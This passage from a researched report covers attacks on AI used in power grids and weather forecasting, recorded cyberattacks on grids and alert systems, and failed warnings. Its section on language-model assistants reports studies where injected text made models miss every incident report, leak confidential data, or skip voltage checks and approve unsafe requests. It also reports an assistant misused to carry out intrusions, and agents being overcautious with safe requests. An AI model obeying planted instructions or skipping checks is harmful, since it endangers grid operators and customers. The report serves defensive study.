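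If the AI wrongly judges the grid stable, the operator may leave it in a condition where the next fault would break it apart. This error is more dangerous than a false verdict of "unstable", which makes the operator pay for unnecessary precautions.

Falsifying the grid's measurements and fooling the classifier can produce the same wrong result, but detecting them requires different checks. Suppose a region stays stable as long as it imports no more than 1,000 megawatts, and it is importing 1,020. If an attacker makes the meters show 990, even a perfect simulation would show the region as stable. An attacker targeting the classifier would leave the import reading at 1,020 and slightly alter other readings that matter little to physical stability, until the classifier labels the region stable. A full simulation using the same readings would expose this second attack but not the first. Running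 one whenever the classifier's result is close to its dividing line would therefore catch many of the classifier's own errors.

The altered readings must also obey the laws of electricity, and for some operating conditions there may be no set of small changes that both obeys those laws and changes the AI's assessment.

An attacker could instead poison the training data by relabelling unstable cases as stable. *A Multi-module Robust Method for Transient Stability Assessment* (2024) proposes a defence against such false labels. The labels come from simulations, so staff can rerun a sample and compare the results, which makes tampering easier to detect than in a utility's archive of past demand.

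Researchers have reported this weakness in grid classifiers since at least 2018, when Chen, Tan and Deka published *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*. They misled a classifier of power-quality disturbances, such as brief voltage dips, and a forecast of buildings' electricity use. Neither error would black out a grid by itself. A false "stable" verdict could cause a blackout only if the operator relied on it and the fault in question then occurred.

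### Language models that assist operators

A language-model assistant receives text such as alarms, incident reports and the output of other software. It returns a summary or recommendation or, if developers have set it up as an agent, runs calculations and changes settings. This gives attackers another method, called prompt injection, in which they put instructions in the text in the hope that the model will follow them.

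Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, had five language models read 423 short messages from public news sources and decide whether each described an incident at a renewable energy facility. The models were right 89 to 94% of the time on the unaltered messages. When the researchers added a sentence to each message telling the model what to answer, accuracy fell to between 33.5% and 59.3%, depending on the model and the instruction.

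Accuracy understates one of these failures. When the added text told the models to answer "no", all five did so for every message. A utility that relied on such a tool to learn of incidents would have missed them all. The models still scored 52.2% because slightly more than half of the messages described no incident.

The attacker in this test could add text to a message but could not see the model's answers. That level of access is easy to get when the messages come from the public. Li and colleagues also got all five models to disclose data they had been told to keep confidential. The data were public statistics on electricity meters, but in a control room they might include the layout of the network, which helps an attacker plan false data injection. The test did not involve a grid, and the models are now old, the most recent being Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.

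Newer models resisted attacks better in a test that did include a simulated grid. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, asked agents based on three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models to let solar plants on a 123-bus local network export more power. Some of the requests would have raised the voltage above its limit, and false data from the solar plants hid this from the usual software. A simple script that relied on the software approved every unsafe request. The agents also read customers' smart meters, which the attacker could not alter, and caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests.

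The agents had chosen to make that check, and a written note could persuade them to skip it. When a note said that verification was not required, two of the three models approved unsafe requests, three out of 87 in total. Honest mistakes in the network's records did slightly more harm. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong one of the supply's three phases, the agents caused five violations in 69 unsafe requests. The unsafe requests would have raised the voltage to at most about 1.5% above the limit, so none of these errors would have cut off a customer. The agents were also cautious with safe requests, allowing only 68 to 76% of the extra solar power in them.

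Assistants also fail without interference. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that tries to repair a grid with overloaded lines or abnormal voltages. It fully repaired 61.5% of cases on a 14-bus network, 46.2% on a 30-bus network and 23.1% on a 57-bus network. The rate fell partly because the larger networks needed more steps than the agent was allowed. The researchers counted a repair only if a conventional calculation confirmed it.

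The same kind of calculation can protect a working grid. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that tries each action in a simulated copy of the grid and undoes it if the result is bad. This should stop an action that is wrong for the grid as the software represents it, whether the cause is a poor model or a planted instruction. But Xia points out that if the agent and the simulated copy use the same false data, their results will match but both be wrong.

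### How close the tests come to a blackout

The table compares the main experiments by what the attacker could do and what happened to the simulated grid.

| Experiment | Task of the AI | Test grid | What the attacker knew or controlled | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agah and colleagues | Calculating the dispatch | 200 buses | Training data and rough design of the network | Dispatches outside the limits, which no grid carried out |
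| Parker | Predicting voltages and flows | 14 buses | The network's internals | Wrong predictions |
| Chen and colleagues | Controlling voltage | 6 and 39 buses | Measurements, and answers to queries | Overloaded lines and voltages outside the limits |
| Chen and colleagues | Switching lines | Competition grid | Measurements, and answers to queries | Failure of the simulated grid after 5 steps instead of 18 |
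| *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* | Controlling voltage | 123 buses | The agent's inputs and internals | Voltages outside the limits |
| Li and colleagues | Sorting incident reports | None | Text added to messages | Missed reports |
| Xia | Approving solar output | 123 buses | Data from solar plants, and a misleading note | Voltages slightly above the limit |

Only the line-switching test ended in anything like a blackout, and the agent in that test was heading for failure even without the attack. In the competition's simulator, a run ends when the grid can no longer supply its customers. The simulator also disconnects a line that stays overloaded for several steps, as a protective relay would, so one bad action can start a cascading failure. It does not calculate how many people would lose power or for how long.

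On the 6-bus network, by contrast, the overload continued for hours. On a real grid, a relay might have disconnected the line, which would have protected the equipment but shifted the line's power onto other lines. An operator might also have seen the alarm and stopped the battery from charging. The result could therefore overstate or understate the harm.

It is just as hard to judge how the small size of the test grids affects the results. The 14-bus network represents part of the American Midwest in the early 1960s, and one bad decision or false demand forecast matters more there than it would in Texas. A real grid has spare routes for power and many more plants to fall back on. But a model for a real grid also has thousands of inputs, so an attacker who can reach enough of them can combine more small changes.

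The tests also simplify the software around the AI. Agah and colleagues left the N-1 rule out of their dispatch problem, although this rule limited the damage in the attacks that Chu and colleagues simulated. A neural network that had learned to follow the rule might give similar protection, or it might lose that safety margin too when its training data is poisoned.

Chen and colleagues' agents acted without human approval. Requiring a person to approve each action would protect the grid only if that person could recognize a bad one. Most operators would question a battery that charges at peak demand. A change to the connections in a substation is harder to judge at a glance, because there are too many combinations for anyone to know, and researchers want agents for this job to find useful ones that people would miss.

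## Recorded attacks on weather data, public alerts and power grids

Attackers have blacked out parts of a country, set off a city's tornado sirens and disabled an alert service used by local governments across the United States. None of the recorded cases involved misleading an AI model. The table lists the best documented incidents since 2014. The last, in Paris, is suspected with good reason but still unconfirmed.

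| Date | Target | What attackers altered or stopped | Effect | Who was responsible | AI model misled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2014 | NOAA | Four websites, plus services that NOAA took offline in response | Gaps in satellite data, while forecasts continued | China, according to a US congressman who cited NOAA | None reported |
| 23 December 2015 | Three Ukrainian power distribution companies | Circuit breakers, opened remotely | More than 225,000 customers without power for 1 to 6 hours | Russian state actors, according to the US government | None reported |
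| 17 December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | Circuit breakers, opened by malicious software | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors | None reported |
| 7–8 April 2017 | Outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas | All 156 sirens, set off without an emergency | A false alarm lasting more than 90 minutes | Nobody publicly identified | None reported |
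| 10 October 2022 | A Ukrainian substation | Circuit breakers, opened remotely | A power cut of undisclosed size during missile strikes | Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, according to the security company Mandiant | None reported |
| November 2025 | CodeRED, a US emergency alert platform | The platform itself, plus stolen user data | Many local governments without their usual alert service | A ransomware gang called INC, which claimed the attack | None reported |
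| December 2025 | Polish wind and solar farms, heat and power plants, and a manufacturer | Control equipment and computer files | No interruption to electricity or heat from the attacks of 29 December | A group linked to Russia, though analysts disagree about which one | None reported |
| 6 and 15 April 2026 | A temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, Paris | Probably the air around the sensor | Two false daily maximums and several winning bets | Unknown, with no arrest by late April | None reported |

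### Weather data

In November 2014 NOAA confirmed that an internet attack had compromised four of its websites. The agency had taken some services offline in response, but said it had kept delivering forecasts throughout. The Washington Post reported that security teams had also sealed off satellite data needed for aviation, shipping and disaster planning. Representative Frank Wolf said NOAA had told him the attackers were Chinese, but the agency did not publicly name anyone.

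Nobody reported that the intruders had changed a measurement. The harm came from missing data, which is easier for a weather service to handle than false data. When a reading doesn't arrive, data assimilation keeps the value from the last short-range forecast for that spot, and staff can see that the reading is missing. A false reading makes the analysis less accurate without alerting staff in this way.

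Somebody seems to have changed temperature measurements in Paris. Polymarket, an online betting site, takes bets on the highest temperature a city will record on a given day. Until mid-April 2026, it settled its Paris bets with readings from a station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the temperature recorded there jumped by 4 and 5 degrees, and both times the jump set the maximum for the day, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

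The second jump is better documented. The temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling as usual when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays The New York Times, gives 16.1 °C at nine o'clock, 22.2 °C at half past nine and 16.1 °C again at ten. Those figures look like conversions from whole degrees Fahrenheit, which would explain the small differences.

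Accounts of 6 April differ more. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that the temperature rose four degrees in 12 minutes at about half past six, then fell five minutes later. Antena 3 reports that it rose from 17.8 to 21.1 °C at seven, then declined slowly over the next hour.

The bets for the two days came to about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double what Paris temperatures usually attracted that month. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that on 15 April a trader made a profit of $21,398 from a $119 bet, which was 20 times larger than the trader's typical wager. The trader later deleted the account. For 6 April, Clubic reports that one user won $16,500, while *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier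 Kim, puts the winnings at $14,000.

Several people outside the weather service noticed the spikes. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, had set up automatic alerts for extreme temperature changes. Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, reported both spikes to Météo-France, and traders questioned the results on a weather forum. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the jump of 15 April.

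Météo-France technicians then examined the data and inspected the station. The agency filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it had based the complaint partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but its spokesman declined to describe them. Weather enthusiasts suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed the cause. Clubic reports that the sensor stood behind a metre-high fence beside a public road, without camera surveillance, and that police had made no arrest by late April. On 19 April Polymarket switched to readings from another Paris airport, Le Bourget.

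There is strong evidence that someone tampered with the sensor but only weak evidence of who did it, because a trader can win an unlikely bet by luck or because somebody else interfered.

The tampering was also far cruder than anything in the simulations, partly because bets on unlikely outcomes pay more. A profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake means that the market price implied a chance of about 1 in 180. At an implied chance of 1 in 4, the same stake would have earned $357, and the trader would have needed to risk about $7,100 to make the same profit. A small, believable change to the reading would have been harder to spot, but it would usually have paid much less because other traders would already have considered the result possible.

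Nobody has reported that either spike affected a forecast. Quality control and data assimilation handle isolated errors best, and no neighbouring station recorded these spikes. Even if Météo-France had left them in its archive, two evenings among decades of readings would hardly change what a model learned from the data.

The bets had no such protection, because one reading from one station settled them. Hallali's clients buy insurance with the same weakness, because it pays out automatically when the weather meets certain conditions, without proof of loss. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the airport's readings directly for takeoffs, landings and choosing runways, and Hallali warned that an error in them can be dangerous. Tampering with one instrument matters most where people or programs act on its raw reading before anyone compares it with others.

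Gamblers tampered with weather data long before machine learning existed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska describes speculators who blocked the pipes of rain gauges in the 19th century. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers, and the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures on it.

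### Alert channels

Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, somebody set off all 156 of Dallas's outdoor sirens, which warn of tornadoes and other emergencies. They sounded on and off for more than an hour and a half before officials shut the system down, and thousands of people called the emergency number. The attack did not involve weather forecasts. The city concluded that someone had imitated the radio signal that activates the sirens, but the culprit has not been publicly identified.

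Cities and counties across the United States used the CodeRED platform to phone and text residents about evacuations, floods and severe weather. In November 2025 a ransomware gang (criminals who lock up a victim's computers and demand payment) broke into it and damaged it so badly that its owner, Crisis24, abandoned it and moved customers to a new system. The most recent usable backup dated from March, so people who had signed up since then had to sign up again. The gang also stole names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords.

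Local governments turned to social media and other channels in the meantime. The gang wanted money, and as far as anyone knows the loss of warnings was a side effect. For a town with a flood coming, it would have been just as serious as a deliberate attack on the alerts. Because so many governments used the same supplier, one intrusion disabled all their alerts at once. Missing warnings are also harder to notice than false alarms, which people recognize within minutes, because people who don't receive a warning may not know there was one to receive.

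### Power grids

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid, at three Ukrainian distribution companies. They worked remotely with legitimate login details, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) by ICS-CERT, the US government team that then handled industrial security. More than 225,000 customers lost power. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to course notes from LMU Munich (2026), which call this the first publicly confirmed power cut caused by a cyberattack.

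The attackers also damaged the computers that staff needed to undo the switching. The companies went back to manual operation, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. Crews could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand, which kept the outage to a few hours. A grid that depended more on automation and had fewer people trained to run it manually might have taken longer to recover. The US government blamed Russian state actors in a 2021 addition to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's public alert on the attack.

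A year later, malicious software opened breakers at a transmission substation north of Kyiv, cutting power to part of the city for about an hour. The software could send switching commands without a human operator. Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the attackers had hoped to cause much more damage. In his reading, they also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before it is damaged, so that the grid would be vulnerable when staff restored power. That part of the attack failed. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of hacks, including those that caused both blackouts.

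The third Ukrainian case came on 10 October 2022, during the full-scale war. Hackers opened breakers at a substation on the same day that Russia began a wave of missile strikes on infrastructure across the country. A year later Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described the attack and attributed it to Sandworm, the group also usually blamed for the 2015 attack. Mandiant did not say how many customers lost power. The missiles did far more damage to Ukraine's electricity supply than the hackers did.

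In Poland on 29 December 2025, during a period of low temperatures and snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They destroyed equipment and data. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the national computer emergency team CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, and the attack on the plant did not interrupt the heating. Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) also reports no harm to energy generation or distribution.

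After investigating for more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted a second heat and power plant that December.

Analysts agree on a link to Russia but disagree about which group was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed a different group, Sandworm, with moderate confidence. The difference matters for predicting future attacks because Sandworm has repeatedly cut off power, while Berserk Bear was better known for spying.

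In 2026 US agencies also warned about industrial controllers that can be reached from the internet. These are small computers that run pumps, valves and switches. An attacker who reaches one may be able to operate the machine it controls. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and the drinking water was unaffected. The energy industry commonly uses the same kind of controller.

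### Whether attackers simply took the easier way

Attackers can do more harm to the grid with less effort by controlling it directly than by misleading its software. In the simulations by Chu and colleagues, an attacker who controlled hundreds of meters still needed another component to fail. The attackers in Ukraine had login details at three companies and cut off 225,000 customers in one afternoon.

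That comparison makes the Ukrainian attack sound easier than it was, because the intruders had spent months inside the companies' networks before they opened any breakers. But an attack on a model would have required most of the same work, since falsifying many readings at once also takes deep access to the network. Once inside, an attacker can open a breaker and know what will happen, whereas a false reading has to pass the checks, change the estimate and change the dispatch, and even then it does harm only if something else happens to go wrong.

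The Polish case fits this pattern less well. The attackers had reached control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms. In principle, they might have used that access to report false output and disturb the operators' forecasts. They chose destruction instead, and no customer lost power. Destruction was easier than falsifying data, but it was no more effective that day. An attacker who wants to frighten a country or show what is possible may still prefer visible destruction, even if it doesn't cut power.

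In some of the other cases, the attackers' motives explain their choice of target better than technical difficulty does. A ransomware gang needs its victim to notice the attack. Whoever set off the sirens in Dallas presumably wanted to make noise. In Paris, the money depended on a thermometer reading, so misleading a forecast model would have achieved nothing.

One explanation for the lack of attacks on AI is that there has been very little AI to attack. Five of the eight incidents in the table happened before ECMWF, the National Hurricane Center and NOAA adopted AI models in 2025, and grid operators still give machine learning only a small role. The record of attacks since 2014 is therefore useful for understanding how people attack grids, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would attack an AI weather model if many decisions depended on one.

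Such attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. Every incident in the table was discovered because it had obvious effects, such as a blackout, sirens or a jump of 5 degrees in 12 minutes. But the simulations on grids and on GenCast showed that false data can get past statistical checks, so the table could be missing attacks designed to go undetected.

Stuxnet is a precedent for hidden tampering, though it did not target a power grid or weather service. This malicious software, discovered in 2010 after spreading for at least a year, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Ralph Langner, an industrial security analyst, found that it recorded normal readings and played them back to the control system while the machines ran outside their safe limits. States are evidently willing to build such software. But Stuxnet caused the damage by controlling the equipment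 directly, and the false readings only hid the attack from operators and ordinary monitoring software.

How much we can infer from the lack of any recorded attack of this kind depends on how often a hidden attack would be recognised. If, for illustration, each had a 10% chance of being recognised, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, for five attacks and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, for twenty. On that assumption, a clean record is good evidence that such attacks are not common, but a few could easily have gone unrecognised.

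The 10% is a guess, and the true figure may be higher because attacks that do serious harm leave more evidence than those that do none. After a major blackout, investigators compare records from many devices, including some the attacker may not have reached, and false readings would have to match all of them to go unnoticed. Market fraud leaves a record of profitable trades, which drew attention to the Paris case beyond weather enthusiasts. Forecasters also see within days whether a storm did what a model predicted.

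An attack could go unnoticed because forecasts often go wrong for natural reasons, and a wrong forecast would not necessarily prompt a criminal investigation. If a meteorologist suspected tampering with the finished analysis, rebuilding it from the original observations would reveal the difference. But if the attacker had slipped false observations past quality control, the rebuilt analysis would contain the same error. Even the crude tampering in Paris worked twice, nine days apart, although Infoclimat had flagged the first spike.

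Attackers with extensive access to power grids seem to have had easier options than misleading the software. They have repeatedly chosen other ways to use that access, and simulations suggest that misleading the software would have gained them little. AI weather models have been in operation for too few years to support a conclusion either way, so the absence of any observed attack on them should reassure people only slightly.

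### How AI changes the skill an intrusion needs

AI is more immediately relevant to these incidents as a tool for attackers. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of computer intrusions more effective and efficient over the following two years. It expected that advanced attacks would still require skilled people until 2027.

Six months later the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The AI also made things up, including login details that did not work, so the attackers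 had to check its output.

In August 2025, Anthropic had described a less sophisticated user, a single criminal who used the same assistant to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services, and extort them. Such an operation would previously have taken a team. Both accounts come from the company whose product was misused, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. Neither describes an attack on a power grid or a weather service.

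If the trend continues, it should first make the ordinary attacks in the table easier. The Ukrainian blackouts took months of work by a state's specialists, who had to learn how unfamiliar industrial equipment behaved before they could use it. An AI assistant that can read manuals and write software shortens that work, and it could also help with the mathematics of attacking a forecast model. It helps less with access, because attackers still have to get into the substation's network or put false readings into enough instruments at once. The organisations that protect those networks and instruments need the same defences against either kind of attack. As long as a stolen login is enough to open a breaker, a capable attacker has little reason to learn how to deceive the model that advises the operator.

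## What missed warnings and false alarms have done

No recorded attack is known to have hurt anyone through a false forecast. The closest evidence of what a false forecast could do comes from warnings that failed by accident. Floods in Germany's Ahr valley in 2021 and around Valencia, Spain, in 2024 killed more than 360 people after warnings came late. In both places the rain forecast was good, and most of the problems occurred in turning it into a warning.

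### When a warning is worth its cost

Officials who order an evacuation cannot wait until they are certain. Evacuating has a cost, *C*, which people pay whether or not the storm comes. It avoids a loss, *L*, only if the storm does come. If the probability of the storm is *p*, evacuating is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose evacuating a town causes a loss of 1, in any unit, but avoids a loss of 20 if disaster strikes. Evacuating is then worthwhile when the risk is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. With a forecast of 30%, the expected loss from staying is 6, so officials evacuate. If an attacker lowers the forecast to 2%, the expected loss seems to be only 0.4, and everyone stays. The real risk is still 30%, so the false forecast has raised the town's expected loss from 1 to 6.

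An attack on the forecast changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the evacuation threshold. Even lowering the probability from 90% to 10% would make no difference, because officials would evacuate in both cases. In this example, causing a false alarm also does less damage than suppressing a justified warning. If the true risk is 2% and the attacker raises the forecast to 30%, the town spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4. The net loss is 0.6, compared with 5 for the missed evacuation.

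The same rule makes false alarms unavoidable. When the probability is exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 evacuations will turn out unnecessary, even if the forecast probability is accurate and officials decide correctly every time.

### Where four warnings failed

A warning can fail at the forecast, the decision to warn, the delivery, or the public's response. The table shows these steps separately for three missed or late warnings and one false alarm.

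| Case | Forecast or detection | Decision to warn | Delivery | Public response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahr valley, July 2021 | Good for rain, doubtful for the river | Late | Patchy | Little time to respond | At least 135 |
| Valencia, October 2024 | Good for rain | Late | Worked once officials used it | Too late for most victims | 229 |
| Türkiye, February 2023 | Failed: far too low a magnitude | Automatic, and wrong as a result | Strongest alert reached 469 phones | Most people had nothing to respond to | About 62,000, including Syria |
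| Hawaii, January 2018 | No threat existed | Failed: sent by mistake | Worked for the alert, slow for the correction | Fear, and jammed emergency lines | None reported |

### Two floods that forecasters saw coming

On the morning of 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency, AEMET, had Valencia under a red warning, its highest level. Orain's *Year of DANA everything failed the chronology of the day* (2025) records that the agency extended the warning northwards at 7:30 and that a ravine overflowed at Chiva, west of the city, at 11:30. Safe Communities Portugal's *Spain floods most victims died before civil protection alert* reports that water was entering streets and garages by about 6:30 in the evening and sweeping cars away by 7:00. Most of the victims disappeared between 7:00 and 8:00, before the regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 8:11.

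The head of the region's emergency call service has said that officials were already discussing whether to send the phone alert at 6:35 p.m., Ara reports in *The head of 112 assures that at 18:35 they already studied sending*. That was an hour and a half before the phones sounded, and before most of the victims disappeared.

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the deaths, called the alert "late and mistaken", according to TerraDaily. In GDN Online's translation, she wrote that "the problem doesn't lie in the absence of information" and that those in power had ignored, misunderstood or failed to act on it. The People's Party, which governs the region, had blamed an information blackout by AEMET and the river authority. Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* reports that the judge considered this blackout "non-existent" and that a higher provincial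 court had also rejected the claim.

In February 2026 the investigating judge found evidence of "total negligence" by Carlos Mazón, the regional president at the time of the flood, and a causal link between the missing alert and the deaths. She referred his case to a higher court, according to The Olive Press' *Judge says former president Carlos Mazon should stand trial for total negligence* (2026). Her conclusions are not a verdict. At a parliamentary inquiry in April, a member also asked the forecaster, AEMET, when it had explicitly told the regional government that the situation could be extraordinary (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The question matters because the people responsible for acting on a correct forecast may not understand it.

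The warning failure in the Ahr flood of 14 and 15 July 2021 is harder to trace to one step. Forecasting a flood requires calculating how much rain will fall and how high a particular river will rise. Helmholtz Klima's *One year after the flood* calls the rainfall forecasts excellent but questions whether the European flood-warning system turned them into adequate warnings for small river basins like the Ahr's. The district didn't tell people near the river to leave until shortly after 11 in the evening, when the flood had already destroyed houses upstream. Germany also had no system for sending an alert to every phone in an area until 2023.

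The state parliament's inquiry did not settle who was to blame. It held 226 witness interviews and heard 23 experts, according to DKKV, a German disaster-prevention committee. Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster* reports that in the inquiry's final report, the governing parties pointed to failings by the former district administrator, while the opposition blamed the state government and lower authorities. Prosecutors closed their investigation of the administrator in April 2024, partly because they could not establish that a different response would have saved lives.

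Early warning in Germany has improved since the 2021 Ahr Valley flood, but better warnings cannot replace physical protection. Holger Schüttrumpf, a water engineer, said five years after the flood that similar rain in any of 33 comparable parts of the country would flood about as much land, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's adaptation efforts still lagging five years after Ahr Valley flood disaster*. People in those areas therefore depend heavily on warnings, and a missed one could still do great harm.

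### An algorithm that mistook a great earthquake for a small one

In Türkiye, the failure began in the software of Google's earthquake alert system. The system uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect shaking, estimates the earthquake's magnitude and sends warnings before the slower, more damaging waves arrive. Its strongest alert, "Take Action", fills the screen and makes a loud noise even on a silenced phone. A weaker alert, "Be Aware", doesn't override the silent setting.

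The first earthquake of 6 February 2023 struck at 4:17 in the morning, when most people were asleep. It had a magnitude of 7.8. Seven seconds after it began, the system put it at 4.5, and its highest estimate was 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. The scale is logarithmic, and each whole step means about 32 times as much energy:

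10^(1.5 × (7.8 − 4.9)) ≈ 22,000

The system therefore underestimated the energy at least 22,000-fold. It sent its stronger alert, "Take Action", to 469 phones and "Be Aware" to about half a million, as BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports. Ten million people were close enough to have received "Take Action", with up to 35 seconds' notice. The system estimated a second earthquake that day, of magnitude 7.5, at only 6.3 and sent "Take Action" to 8,158 phones.

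Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again. This time it produced 10 million "Take Action" alerts. The phones had therefore recorded enough information for a much better warning. But the researchers already knew the right answer when they revised the algorithm, so the result does not show how well it would handle the next large earthquake. Google told the BBC that the algorithms in every early-warning system are hard to tune for very large earthquakes, which are rare.

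Nobody knows how many of the deaths a correct alert would have prevented. It would have given people at most 35 seconds of warning, and much less near the epicentre. Many of the victims died in buildings that collapsed.

Still, this case resembles a misled forecast model more than either flood does. The error came from a calculation, and the alerts went out automatically, so no official could question the estimate of 4.9. The mistake also stayed out of public view. Google at first told the BBC that the system had "performed well", and more than two years passed before its researchers published the details.

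### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency agency had been running an exercise, and the employee who sent the alert had missed or misunderstood the part of the instructions that identified the exercise as a test and believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The agency did not require a second person to confirm a missile alert.

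The agency announced on social media after 13 minutes that the alert was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels as the original, according to *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the FCC, the US communications regulator. In the meantime, many calls to the emergency number did not get through, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. A false alarm can therefore put people in danger even if they stay indoors, because someone who has a heart attack or a house fire may be unable to get help.

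The regulator concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. The Hawaii alert did not involve a forecast, and one person could send it to the whole state. An attacker who altered a weather model to cause a false alarm would first have to convince forecasters.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

The harm from one false alarm usually ends within hours. Repeated false alarms could do lasting harm if they lead people to stop responding to warnings, a problem researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Roulston and Smith (2004) included this effect when calculating how probable an event should be before a warning is issued. They found that if false alarms make people less likely to comply, the best probability threshold can be higher than the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss those precautions would prevent.

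To see why, suppose that over a few years a town has 100 days with a 6% risk of a destructive storm and 20 days with a 50% risk, so it can expect 16 storms. As before, acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20 if a storm hits. Assume that half the residents obey warnings if the town warns on all 120 days, and 90% obey if it warns only on the 20 riskiest.

| When the town warns | Warnings | False alarms | Total cost if everyone obeys | Total cost if false alarms reduce trust |
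|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk above 5% | 120 | 104 | 120 | 220 |
| Only on the 20 riskiest days | 20 | 10 | 140 | 158 |

The lower threshold is better if everyone heeds the warnings, but if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, the higher one is better, even though it leaves six storms without any warning. The right policy depends on how much false alarms reduce compliance, and the evidence on that is mixed.

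The strongest evidence that false alarms have a large effect comes from deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After accounting for other differences between the tornadoes, they found that expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and injuries 14 to 32% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical difference between areas. But casualty records don't show what people did when they heard the warning, so something else about those areas could explain part of the difference.

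*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of people taken within a month of a tornado warning in their county. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms as very rare, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. People's perception of the false alarm ratio did not predict whether they had acted on the warning, but the actual ratio did. A ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking action. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about this result. It is strange that a ratio people misjudge so badly should affect their behaviour, though they might respond to experience without being able to estimate the ratio.

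A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in their counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39%. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken shelter or made other preparations. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to follow future warnings, and 38% expected to second-guess them. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude when a warning proved false, but not more anger.

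Chance probably doesn't fully explain why the two surveys disagree. For each 10-point rise in the false alarm ratio, the odds of acting fell by 7 to 28% in Trainor and colleagues' data, while in Lim and colleagues' first pair of surveys the change was between a 3% fall and a 15% rise. These are 95% confidence ranges calculated from the published figures. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent warning, whereas Lim and colleagues asked an online panel about a past tornado. Almost a third of that panel lived in counties where every warning had been false, which makes it harder to compare high and low ratios.

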